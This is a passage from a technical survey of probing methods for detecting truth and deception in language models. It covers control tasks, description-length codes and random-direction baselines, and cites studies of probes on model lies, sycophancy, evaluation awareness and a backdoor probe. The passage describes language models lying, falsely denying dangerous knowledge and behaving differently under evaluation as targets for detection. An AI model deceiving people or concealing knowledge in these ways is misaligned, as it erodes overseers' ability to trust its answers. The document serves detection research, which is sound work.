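Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both kinds of structured label in a study of reasoning. They had a model write out its reasoning and saved the activation at each token. They then inserted each saved activation into a run in which the model had to answer directly, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the saved activation.

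They knew that a probe could do well by estimating how far along a token is in the reasoning, because early activations lead to the right answer more often than later ones. Splitting the data by question does not remove this shortcut, because every chain of reasoning has a first token, a second token and so on.

One control assigned the same random label to every activation at a given position. The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that each position kept its own success rate. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes reached an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the control probes with a random label per position and 0.552 for those with labels shuffled within positions. Position therefore accounts for only a small part of the real probes' performance on average.

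Some tasks differ from the average. On multistep arithmetic, the control with labels shuffled within positions scored about 0.70, against 0.88 for the real probe, so position matters much more there. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that all 50 probes have positive selectivity under this control, but for at least one of them this is not evidence that the probe works. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probe for causal judgement scored 0.524, barely above chance, and its selectivity is positive, at 0.042, because the control probe happened to score about 0.48.

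The two selectivities, 0.221 and 0.284, are not directly comparable either. A probe that could read positions perfectly and memorize a label for each would get an AUROC of 1 on the first control but a much lower one on the second, because a position's success rate only loosely predicts individual outcomes. Selectivity can therefore be larger on the second control, where the highest achievable AUROC is lower.

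Shuffling labels within positions also rules out position as the explanation for a probe's accuracy, which a plain capacity test cannot do. The same method would work for other correlated features, for instance by shuffling truth labels only among statements to which the model assigns similar probability. If a truth probe measured probability instead of truth, it would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

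Shuffling labels within each level of a suspected feature only works if both labels occur at each level. In the Apollo team's training pairs, the instruction alone determines the label, so shuffling within each type of instruction would not change any labels. No analysis of those pairs alone can separate deception from the instruction to deceive.

### Controls that only set the baseline

Some published controls are named after Hewitt and Liang's method but cannot measure memorisation. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on sequences and probed them at each position for a running quantity, such as the current depth of nested brackets. For the control, Jiang swapped whole sequences of labels, so that the brackets in one sequence were labelled with the depths from another. This preserves how depth usually changes along a sequence, which shuffling single positions would destroy.

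Control accuracy for bracket depth was between 24.2% and 24.3%, almost exactly what position alone allows, while the real probes reached 100%. The control does give the right baseline, since uniform guessing among the 11 possible depths would give only 9.1%. But the exchanged labels are connected to the test sequences only through position, so no probe, whatever its capacity, could have beaten 24% except by luck.

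A control like this can still overturn a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained neural networks with a hidden layer of 1,024 units to recover the answers to simple word tasks from a model's activations. When the task was to name an object's colour, the networks placed the right colour among their ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time in six models. Networks trained on shuffled answers did as well or better, at 88% to 99%.

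Nadaf required the real score to exceed the control score by at least 0.05, and all six results failed. The test words had not occurred in training, so the networks could not have memorised the answers. Their control scores came from the frequency of the labels. There are few common colour words, so a list of the ten most frequent usually includes the right one. For a truth or deception probe, the equivalent mistake is to report 90% accuracy on data in which 90% of the replies are honest. AUROC avoids this mistake because a probe that gives every reply the same score gets 0.5.

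### Whether to limit the probe at all

Control tasks favour probes that memorise little, and these are usually simple. A simple probe may miss information that the model holds in a nonlinear form. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge this argument for larger probes, and Nadaf's experiments give it some support. In one model, reading the activations through the model's own output layer put the correct first letter of a word among the top ten guesses in only 8% of cases. The neural network probe reached 91%, against 35% for its control. Label frequencies cannot explain that difference, and a researcher who used only the simpler method would have concluded that the activations did not encode the letter.

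However, a large probe may compute the label itself instead of reading it from the layer. Suppose a layer encodes whether a statement contains "not", and separately whether the claim without the "not" is true, but has not yet combined the two. The true statements are the true claims without "not" and the false claims with it. If the two features are the axes of a square, true statements occupy one pair of opposite corners and false statements the other, so a linear probe cannot separate them. A probe with a small hidden layer can do so easily, and its accuracy would suggest that the model's layer encodes the truth of negated statements when it encodes only the two separate features.

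Random labels cannot settle this dispute. They contain no rule, so they test how much a probe can memorize, not how much it can compute. For example, when Huq and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a nonlinear one, validation accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for the small model OLMo-2-1B, but by only about 0.01 for two larger models. Huq and colleagues suggest that small models may encode the information less linearly. The nonlinear probe may also have completed a step that the small model had not. A shuffled-label score at chance is compatible with both explanations.

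A probe that does part of the computation itself is acceptable for monitoring deception, as long as it works on the kind of data it will be used on, but anyone claiming that a layer represents deception has to rule out that the probe is doing part of the computation.

### When the activations make memorising easier

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which control tasks contradicted other evidence. They put a sequence of adjustable vectors in front of the sentence and trained the vectors until GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, output the part of speech itself, without an external classifier. They compared this prompting method with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers.

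Prompting was the most accurate method on the real tags, at 94.3%, but it also reached 74.5% on random tags. Its selectivity was therefore 19.8 points, against 24.4 for the probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for the linear probe, so by that measure it memorises the most. Prompting learns the least on its own when judged by accuracy after GPT-2's weights were replaced with random numbers. It then got only 13.1% of the real tags right, about the same as always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe got 38.8% and the probe with hidden layers 47.9%.

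To find out why, they ran the random-tag task on the random network as well. Compared with the trained network, control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the probe with hidden layers and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. Accuracy should not have changed if it depended only on the probe. The trained network evidently makes words easier to recognise, which makes their tags easier to memorise.

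This is a sound objection to treating control accuracy as a pure measure of the probe, but it is weaker evidence that prompting is the better method. The adjustable vectors work by influencing GPT-2's computation, so scrambling GPT-2 disables the probe along with the activations it reads. Li, Cotterell and Sachan similarly suggest that noise in the random network hinders the training of the prompt. An external classifier keeps its full capacity when GPT-2's weights change, so the comparison is unequal.

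Control accuracy is still informative when read as a joint property of the probe and the activations. It estimates how well a given probe could memorise labels at a given layer, which is the relevant question for a suspicious score. Comparing layers by selectivity needs more care. In ELMo, the linear probe tagged real words slightly better from the first layer (97.2%) than from the second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because a word's identity is easier to read from the first. Choosing a truth probe's layer by selectivity could therefore favour a layer where cities or scenarios are harder to recognise, even if truth is no easier to read there.

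## Simple probes and description length

Researchers can restrict a probe in advance so that it fits fewer arbitrary labellings, instead of measuring memorisation afterwards. The protection this gives depends on the restriction and the number of examples. It addresses only the capacity confound, because even a very simple probe can detect a feature that merely accompanies truth or deception.

### Ways to restrict a probe

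The penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ in logistic regression, called L2, shrinks all the weights together. At the minimum of the training objective, the weights satisfy

$$w=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_i\big(y_i-p(h_i)\big)\,h_i .$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the weights approach zero and, for every example, $p(h_i)$ approaches the share of positive labels. The sum then becomes proportional to $\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$, so a heavily penalised logistic regression has the same direction as a difference-of-means probe.

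A difference-of-means probe has no weights to tune, but it can reproduce random labels because each training example shifts the probe's direction in favour of its own label. For $N$ random labels and activations that vary equally in $d$ dimensions, the expected training accuracy is about $\Phi(\sqrt{d/N})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,096 dimensions, that is practically 100% for 100 labels, 98% for 1,000 and 79% for 6,084, the size of Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. An unpenalised linear probe would still reach nearly 100% on 6,084 random labels.

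Projecting the activations onto a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most, limits a probe much more strictly. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on ten components can fit every labelling of 11 examples but fewer than one in $10^{16}$ of the labellings of 100. A perfect fit to 100 statements would then be strong evidence against the capacity confound, even without a test set. But the activations may vary less with truth than with topic or length, in which case the projection discards the information about truth.

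An L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, sets many of a probe's weights to exactly zero, so the probe reads only some of the coordinates. But the coordinates are partly arbitrary. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves under standard technical assumptions that if two language models always give the same output scores, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift). Such a map can spread one coordinate over thousands, so a probe with a single non-zero weight in one model might need thousands in another that behaves identically.

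Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, instead train the L1-penalized probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They first pick the 1,024 features whose averages differ most between the two classes. This choice also uses the labels, so the number of weights understates the probe's capacity.

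### Hidden layers, products and attention

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, with three hidden layers and about 1.09 million weights, can combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. A quadratic probe combines them in a more limited way, by adding products of pairs of coordinates. Lee and Kondor found that adding one product of two projections raised AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points on a task about agreement between tokens. They also show that, among probe families with finitely many coefficients, only polynomials up to a fixed degree remain the same under every affine map. But a full quadratic probe on 4,096 dimensions has 8,394,753 coefficients, far more than most safety datasets have labels.

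An attention probe has few weights, but it can choose which tokens to read. If the matrix $A$ has one row of activations per token, Tyagi and Heimersheim compute its score as

$$\operatorname{softmax}(A\theta_q)^{\top}A\theta_v .$$

The vector $\theta_v$ gives each token a score, $\theta_q$ determines how much each token counts, and the output is the weighted average of these scores. The probe has only about twice as many parameters as a linear probe. But it can concentrate on a different token in each example, such as a name or the word "not", so the parameter count understates its flexibility.

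### Counting bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. A sender has the activations and labels, and a receiver has only the activations. If both have the same probe, the sender can encode each label in $-\log_2 p(y_i\mid h_i)$ bits, which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability and large when the probe is confidently wrong. Without a probe, a label drawn from $K$ equally likely classes takes $\log_2 K$ bits, so 1,000 balanced true/false labels take 1,000 bits.

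The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, though, and sending its weights would be expensive. Even at one bit per weight, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier would cost about 180 times as much as their 6,084 labels. The online code avoids sending the weights. Sender and receiver agree on the form of the probe, its starting values and the training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full cost, both train the probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

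$$L^{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where the blocks end at labels $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$ and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose two probes both reach 95% accuracy after training on 1,000 labels, but one learns faster. Each probe always gives its predicted label a probability equal to its current accuracy.

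| Labels sent | Fast probe: accuracy | Bits | Slow probe: accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | no probe yet | 125.0 | no probe yet | 125.0 |
| 126–250 | 90% | 58.6 | 60% | 121.4 |
| 251–500 | 95% | 71.6 | 70% | 220.3 |
| 501–1,000 | 95% | 143.2 | 90% | 234.5 |
| Total | | 398.4 | | 701.2 |

*Online code lengths in an invented example.*

Once trained on all 1,000 labels, either probe could encode them in about 286 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the description length as the bits needed to describe the probe, which is 112 bits for the fast probe and 415 for the slow one.

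Their other method, the variational code, charges for the weights directly. It replaces each weight with a range of plausible values, and weights that don't need to be precise cost less. Training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\Vert\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights fixed in advance, $\beta$ is the learned one, and the first term measures how many bits it takes to specify $\beta$ given $\alpha$.

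### Real and random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its random-tag control, using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units that had shown low selectivity.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
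| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

*Online code length in thousands of bits, from Voita and Titov.*

Layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so the probe can easily memorise a tag for each word. At this layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. The variational code also removes unneeded units from the probe. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

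Part of the gap in code length is unavoidable, because no probe can predict the random tag of a word it hasn't seen. Each new word therefore adds to the code regardless of the probe's capacity. The comparison shows that the real tags are easier to learn than the random ones, but it doesn't measure how many tags the probe could memorise.

The two codes usually agree, but they disagreed on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code for layer 2 was slightly longer with the trained network (56.8 thousand bits) than with random weights in the contextual layers (54.3 thousand), while the online code was shorter with the trained network (55 thousand bits against 65 thousand). Coreference was the only task in the comparison with two labels, as in truth and deception datasets.

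### Code lengths for truth labels

On truth data, description length would have some of the same problems as accuracy. Measuring description length on shuffled labels shows as little about a probe's capacity as measuring accuracy on them, because any probe needs on average at least one bit for each randomly labelled statement. Near-duplicate statements can shorten the code if the sender transmits the label for one version of a fact early and the label for another version later. Sending the labels one topic at a time would reduce that problem.

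Code length also depends on the probe's confidence. A probe that is right 90% of the time and assigns a probability of 90% to its predictions uses 0.47 bits per label. If it assigns 99.9% with the same accuracy, it uses almost one bit per label, which is no better than having no probe. Linear probes trained on small datasets can become overconfident in this way, because when some boundary separates the training examples perfectly, unpenalised logistic regression can keep increasing its weights, and therefore its confidence, indefinitely. A difference-of-means probe outputs a score rather than a probability, so computing its code length requires an extra calibration step.

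### Error curves from 32 to a million labels

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how quickly probes learn to recognise truth, but they computed no code lengths and ran no control tasks. They built pairs of true and false statements that differ only in the answer, using a database of facts such as people's birthplaces and political parties. They put each type of fact in either the training set or the test set, but not both, and tested every probe on 36,000 statements.

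The study compared two probes on 20 models. The first is an L2-penalised logistic regression on the last token at one layer. The second uses every layer, gives each token a linear score, smooths the scores and takes the highest. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the first probe has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352.

The error, defined as 1 minus AUROC, starts at 0.5 and falls towards a floor. For the all-layer probe on the seven Qwen2.5 models, it roughly follows

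$$E(N,D)=E(N)+\big(0.5-E(N)\big)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt N},$$

where $D$ is the number of labels, $N$ the model's parameters in billions, $E(N)$ the floor for that model and $B$ about 3,400. The typical deviation is 0.03. Fitted to each model separately, the curve covers half the distance to the floor after 8,177 labels in the smallest model and after 243 in the largest.

The probe on the largest model needed no more labels than the probe on the smallest, even though it has 655,360 weights and the smaller one has 21,504. The number of labels a probe needs evidently depends more on how clearly the model encodes truth than on the size of the probe.

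Simplicity helped when labels were scarce. With 32 labels on the largest model, the last-token probe beat the all-layer probe by 0.28 AUROC. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe overtook it at about 9,100 labels, but led by less than 0.005 with a million. An attention probe over the last 64 tokens showed the same pattern on three models, trailing the last-token probe by 0.028 to 0.065 with 100 labels and leading it by 0.025 to 0.046 with 10,000.

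These results qualify the claim that simple probes protect against inflated scores. Large probes inflate accuracy on training data and on test sets that share items with it, but unused capacity lowered the score on new types of fact. When a researcher reports only tests on new types of fact, there is little reason to suspect that probe size explains a high score.

With a million labels, adding a hidden layer of 256 units changed AUROC by an average of only −0.001 across 13 models. Azaria and Mitchell's hidden layers may therefore have contributed little, although their models were older and their dataset far smaller.

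Wu and Wei also tried low-rank probes, which map the activations to 4, 16 or 64 dimensions before computing the score, and found them almost identical to the linear probe. They had to be, because two successive linear maps that produce a single number are equivalent to one linear map. Limiting the rank restricted Hewitt and Liang's probe only because it had to choose among 45 tags.

### A handful of positive examples

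Real cases of deception may be rare, so Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on very few positive examples. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9b to detect spam emails, and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect the model's dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that records a model's beliefs before pressuring it to contradict them. They compared balanced training sets with sets that included all available negative examples (1,750 emails or 340 answers), and tested the probes on balanced held-out data.

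With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the five best probes' AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Choosing the five best probes by their scores may exaggerate these gains somewhat.

The extra negatives probably help because they show how ordinary answers vary, which lets the probe discount those differences. They don't help by using up the probe's capacity, since a linear probe with thousands of weights can still fit any labelling of ten positives and 340 negatives.

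But adding more of the same kind of training data didn't reliably help the probes on other kinds of text. When spam probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 with one to ten positives, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.031. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, but multiplying it by ten or twenty made the probes worse. They suspect the probes began to detect the style of the generated emails, which would be a correlated-concept confound introduced by the training data.

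### Simple and complex probes on new kinds of lies

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared probe designs on lies unlike those used for training. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. In the four test sets, which came from the Liars' Bench benchmark, models pretend to be human, deny knowing a user's gender, give wrong answers to hazardous questions, or deny knowing how to do something dangerous.

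| Probe | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Two learned directions | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 | 0.54 |

*Average AUROC over the four test sets, from Moustafa and colleagues. The Mistral figures average two layers, and the Gemma figures average ordinary and sparse-autoencoder activations from one layer.*

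No probe design is consistently best, and the average scores are near or below chance. The quadratic probe's lead on Gemma comes almost entirely from the test set of denials of dangerous knowledge, where it scored about 0.5 and logistic regression about 0.33. Without that test set, both average about 0.55. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests. They also trained the probes on individual tokens but tested them on the average activation over a reply. A linear probe gives the average activation the same score it would get by averaging the token scores, but a quadratic probe doesn't, so this mismatch may have put the quadratic probe at a disadvantage.

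Changing the training data had a much larger effect. Two other probes were logistic regressions on the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?". On Mistral, the one trained on the general training data averaged 0.41, while the one trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. A simple probe can therefore separate the replies within each dataset, but it may do so using features specific to that dataset.

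All five probe designs applied to Mistral's replies scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the denials of dangerous knowledge. These included one that repeatedly removes the direction it has found and trains again. A probe that had only memorised arbitrary labels should score near 0.5 on new data, so scores this far below chance suggest that the probes detect a real feature whose relationship to lying has reversed. Moustafa and colleagues similarly conclude that these lies have an inverted representation compared with direct fabrications.

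### Why a penalty can favour the wrong feature

A penalty on weights can make such a reversal more likely. Suppose truth, with values of +1 and −1, and formality of tone, with values of +10 and −10, both predict the label perfectly in training. An L2 penalty favours tone because its larger values separate the classes with smaller weights. The resulting weights on tone and truth are proportional to (10, 1), the same direction as the difference of means. A true statement in an informal tone then scores $10\times(-10)+1\times1=-99$, and the probe confidently classifies it as false.

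Description length has the same weakness, because a probe can quickly learn an obvious feature that accompanies the concept. Wu and Wei examined 14 public safety datasets, and the all-layer probe reached a median AUROC of 0.90 with only 32 labels. A classifier that used only the words scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on the same datasets. A short description length could therefore reflect vocabulary rather than the intended concept.

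Their own sycophancy dataset has a version of this problem that matched wording cannot remove. In each pair, a user makes a true claim in one conversation and a false claim in the other, and the assistant agrees in both with identical words. The label marks agreement with the false claim. Because the assistant always agrees, a probe can score perfectly by detecting only whether the user's claim is false, and nothing about the assistant's willingness to defer to the user. Using a smaller probe, a stronger penalty or many more labels would not fix this.

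## Random directions, untrained networks and text-only classifiers as baselines

A researcher can also check a probe by replacing one part of the experiment and keeping the rest the same. Replacing the trained direction with a random one tests whether a random direction scores as well. Replacing the model's weights with random numbers tests whether the score depends on what the model learned in training. Replacing the activations with the text tests whether a classifier could score as well from the text alone. Each baseline tests a different explanation for a high score, so a probe can beat one but not another.

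### What a random direction scores

A random direction is not fitted to labels, so the capacity confound can't explain a high score. Random directions can still score well above chance, and a short derivation shows when this happens.

Suppose the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, the matrix that records how much the activations vary in each direction. Let $\Delta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$. On a direction $w$, positive examples have an average score of $w^{\top}\mu^{+}$ and negative ones $w^{\top}\mu^{-}$, each with variance $w^{\top}\Sigma w$. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is therefore normal, with mean $w^{\top}\Delta$ and variance $2w^{\top}\Sigma w$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is

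$$\text{AUROC}(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^{\top}\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

For a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions, $(w^{\top}\Delta)^2$ averages $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/d$, and $w^{\top}\Sigma w$ averages the total variance $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ divided by $d$. The $d$ cancels, so the typical size of the fraction is

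$$r=\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}} .$$

A random direction separates the classes well when the distance between the class means is large compared with the other variation in the activations. The number of coordinates matters only because more coordinates usually add variance.

If two classes have means five standard deviations apart and the activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, the total variance is 4,096 and $r$ is 0.055. With the same separation but equal variation in only 20 dimensions, the total variance is 20 and $r$ is 0.79. The other 4,076 dimensions have no effect on the score, even though the random vector points partly along them.

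| | Variance in 4,096 dimensions | Variance in 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Typical random direction, $\Phi(r)$ | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Average, sign fixed in advance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average, better of the two signs | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Upper edge of the central 95%, sign fixed | 0.54 | 0.94 |

*AUROC in the invented example.*

The difference-of-means probe is almost perfect in both cases. It does far better than a random direction in the first case, but in the second, about one random direction in 40 reaches 0.94.

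The sign also matters. For every random direction that scores 0.79, the opposite direction scores 0.21, so the average with a fixed sign is exactly 0.5 however well the directions separate the classes. If the researcher may reverse any direction that scores below 0.5, the average rises to about

$$\frac12+\frac{\arctan r}{\pi}.$$

Choosing the sign uses the test labels, but only to answer one yes–no question. A random-direction baseline should use the test labels this way if and only if the probe's own sign depends on them.

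### Untrained probes for contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, allows this choice of sign. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested its probes with random starting values and no training. He used UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, and GPT-J, a general language model. He kept only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some easy datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75%.

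Choosing the sign adds little when there is nothing to detect, as with the coin on 400 questions, which reached only 52% in the earlier calculation. Random directions gain much more because they carry information about the classes. By the reasoning above, they would average 75% accuracy if the difference between the two classes made up about half of the total variance. Nearly any direction would then pick up part of that difference, so comparing a probe with a 50% baseline would exaggerate what its training achieved.

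One of the original method's authors replied in the comments that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. The author also doubted that random directions do this well on most models and datasets, and took their success as further evidence that accurate directions are easy to find. The arithmetic is right, and Roger agrees that the trained probes beat the random ones. But the original claim was that a search without labels can recover a model's knowledge. If half the variance already follows the answer, a successful search on those data is weak evidence that the method works in harder cases, where truth is a minor source of variation.

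Roger then tested whether the search finds a unique direction. He trained 20 probes in sequence, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. When he trained them on all the datasets together, their average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% to 91% after he excluded the first direction. But removing a single direction, the difference between the class means, reduced the accuracy of later probes to about 50%.

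The two results are compatible because each of the 20 directions can be orthogonal to the others and still have a component along $\Delta$. If the activations had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the class means were 11.5 apart, $\Delta$ could be split equally among 20 orthogonal directions, each of which would classify 90% of examples correctly. Once the researcher removes $\Delta$, $w^{\top}\Delta$ is zero for every remaining direction, so the formula gives an AUROC of 0.5.

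A model can therefore have many accurate directions without having many separate concepts of truth. The reply makes the related point that directions that sort the examples the same way would be equivalent for most purposes. But when many directions are accurate, it is risky to treat one probe's direction as the place where the model stores its beliefs, because deleting that direction can leave nearly all the information in place.

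Roger also found that the probes overfit. Their test loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss from assigning every answer a probability of 0.4. Accuracy stayed high because a probe can be wrong about one version of a question and still favour the right answer overall. He concluded that the method finds some property shared between datasets, but that nobody knows whether this property is the model's belief.

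### Lies and honest denials in the same words

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared directions for lying with 1,000 random unit vectors on the same test data. They call the central 95% of the random vectors' scores the random band, and say a direction clears the band if its AUROC is at least 0.01 above the upper edge.

They built their main directions without labelled lies. They had a model play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and averaged its activations over its replies in each role. A persona direction is the mean over the deceptive roles minus the mean over the honest ones. They rebuilt a published direction from eight deceptive and seven honest roles, then extended it with ten roles of their own, including four characters who deny knowing things they know.

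One test set came from the Liars' Bench benchmark and contains denials of dangerous knowledge. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it has 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. The extended direction reached an AUROC of 0.912 at the model's middle layer, but a rule based only on wording does about as well. Flagging every answer that denies knowledge catches 125 of the lies (90%) and 135 of the honest answers (7%), which gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. Random directions also did well, with a band that extended to 0.926.

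Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies consisting of the sentence "I do not know the answer." For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials, which differed only in whether the model had been shown to know the answer.

| Model | Upper edge of random band | Persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
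| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

*AUROC on lies and honest denials with the same wording, from Al Zami and colleagues. For Gemma only the opening sentence is the same, and there are only 34 lies.*

The persona directions stayed inside the band on Llama and Qwen. The extended direction was at the edge of the band on Gemma and Mistral. The published direction exceeded the band only on Mistral.

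A direction can score inside the band and still carry information. With 78 lies and 112 honest denials, sampling noise alone would produce a band reaching only about 0.58. The observed band reaches 0.733, so many random directions do separate the two groups on Llama, and a score of 0.721 is about five standard deviations above chance. The comparison undermines the claim that role-play identified a special direction for these lies, since a random direction can do as well.

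The knowledge direction in the last column uses a different contrast. The researchers took 60 questions whose answers the model knows and 60 that nobody could answer, followed each with the same scripted denials, and subtracted the mean activation for the unanswerable questions from the mean for the known ones. The resulting direction scored above the random-direction band on Llama, Mistral and, narrowly, Qwen. But because the questions differed, a direction that detected their subject could beat random directions without detecting whether the model knows the answer. A text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. On Llama, a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.779, statistically indistinguishable from the knowledge direction's 0.793.

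### Which random directions to draw

A uniformly random vector is a weak baseline for a direction computed from activations. Unlike such a vector, averages and differences of activations point mostly along the directions in which activations vary most.

Suppose 20 coordinates have variance 1, the other 4,076 have variance 0.1, and the class means differ by 5 along one of the first 20. A uniformly random direction typically scores 0.57. The difference between two random activations from the same class typically scores 0.67, although it uses no more information about the labels. A probe could therefore beat a uniformly random direction simply because it is derived from activations.

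Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from a published list of 274, divided them into arbitrary groups, and built directions from the groups in the usual way. On Llama, the extended persona direction averaged 0.899 over five kinds of lie, above the random personas' 97.5th percentile of 0.814, so the choice of deceptive and honest roles matters overall. On denials of dangerous knowledge, however, it scored 0.912, below the random personas' 97.5th percentile of 0.938.

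Comparison with random personas also changed the conclusion about the ten added roles. Adding them had raised the average score by 0.101, but about one in six random extensions of a random persona direction gained as much. A comparison with uniformly random vectors could not have tested whether these particular roles were better than others.

### Random probes near 0.5

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, obtained a very different baseline when they tested whether six models encode that they are being evaluated. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts telling the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, then used it to separate 100 prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark, from 100 real conversations. This direction scored above 0.7 at its best layer in every model, while random directions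 stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

An average score near 0.5 for random directions is not evidence on its own, because symmetry guarantees it whenever the sign is fixed. The spread is more informative, and Heidari and colleagues report a narrow band of one standard deviation around the average. The formula then implies that the means of the two kinds of prompt are close together relative to the total variance, so few random directions would separate them well. Ten random draws per layer give a rough estimate of the spread but are too few to locate a 97.5th percentile. Choosing the best layer is also unlikely to explain a score above 0.7, since the earlier estimate for 100 + 100 examples and 80 independent layers was only 0.60.

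The control shows only that the separation is specific to this direction, although they interpret it as showing that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. MASK prompts put a model under pressure to say something false, often in an assigned role, and differ from ordinary conversations in subject, style and purpose. A direction that detected role-play instructions could beat random directions by the same margin. MacDiarmid and colleagues' random-direction comparison for their backdoor probe has a similar limitation.

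The random directions were more informative in a second analysis. Heidari and colleagues had another model rate how clearly each response expressed awareness of being evaluated, and correlated the ratings with the probe's scores. The probe's highest correlation at any layer was below 0.19 in all six models. In four of them, the highest correlation for random directions was larger. This comparison is fair because it used the best layer for both the probe and the random directions, and it removed most of the apparent relationship.

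### Networks with random weights

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a truth direction comes from the model's training or from the probe. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, recorded activations from its twelfth layer for statements about which class an animal belongs to, and trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements. The table gives the AUROC on the remaining 30%.

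| Probe | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Neural network with hidden layers | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.00 |

*AUROC on held-out statements about animals, from Bao and colleagues.*

The support vector machine is a linear probe that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The difference-of-means score of 0.58 may be luck, since on a test of 50 true and 50 false statements it would be only 1.4 standard deviations above chance.

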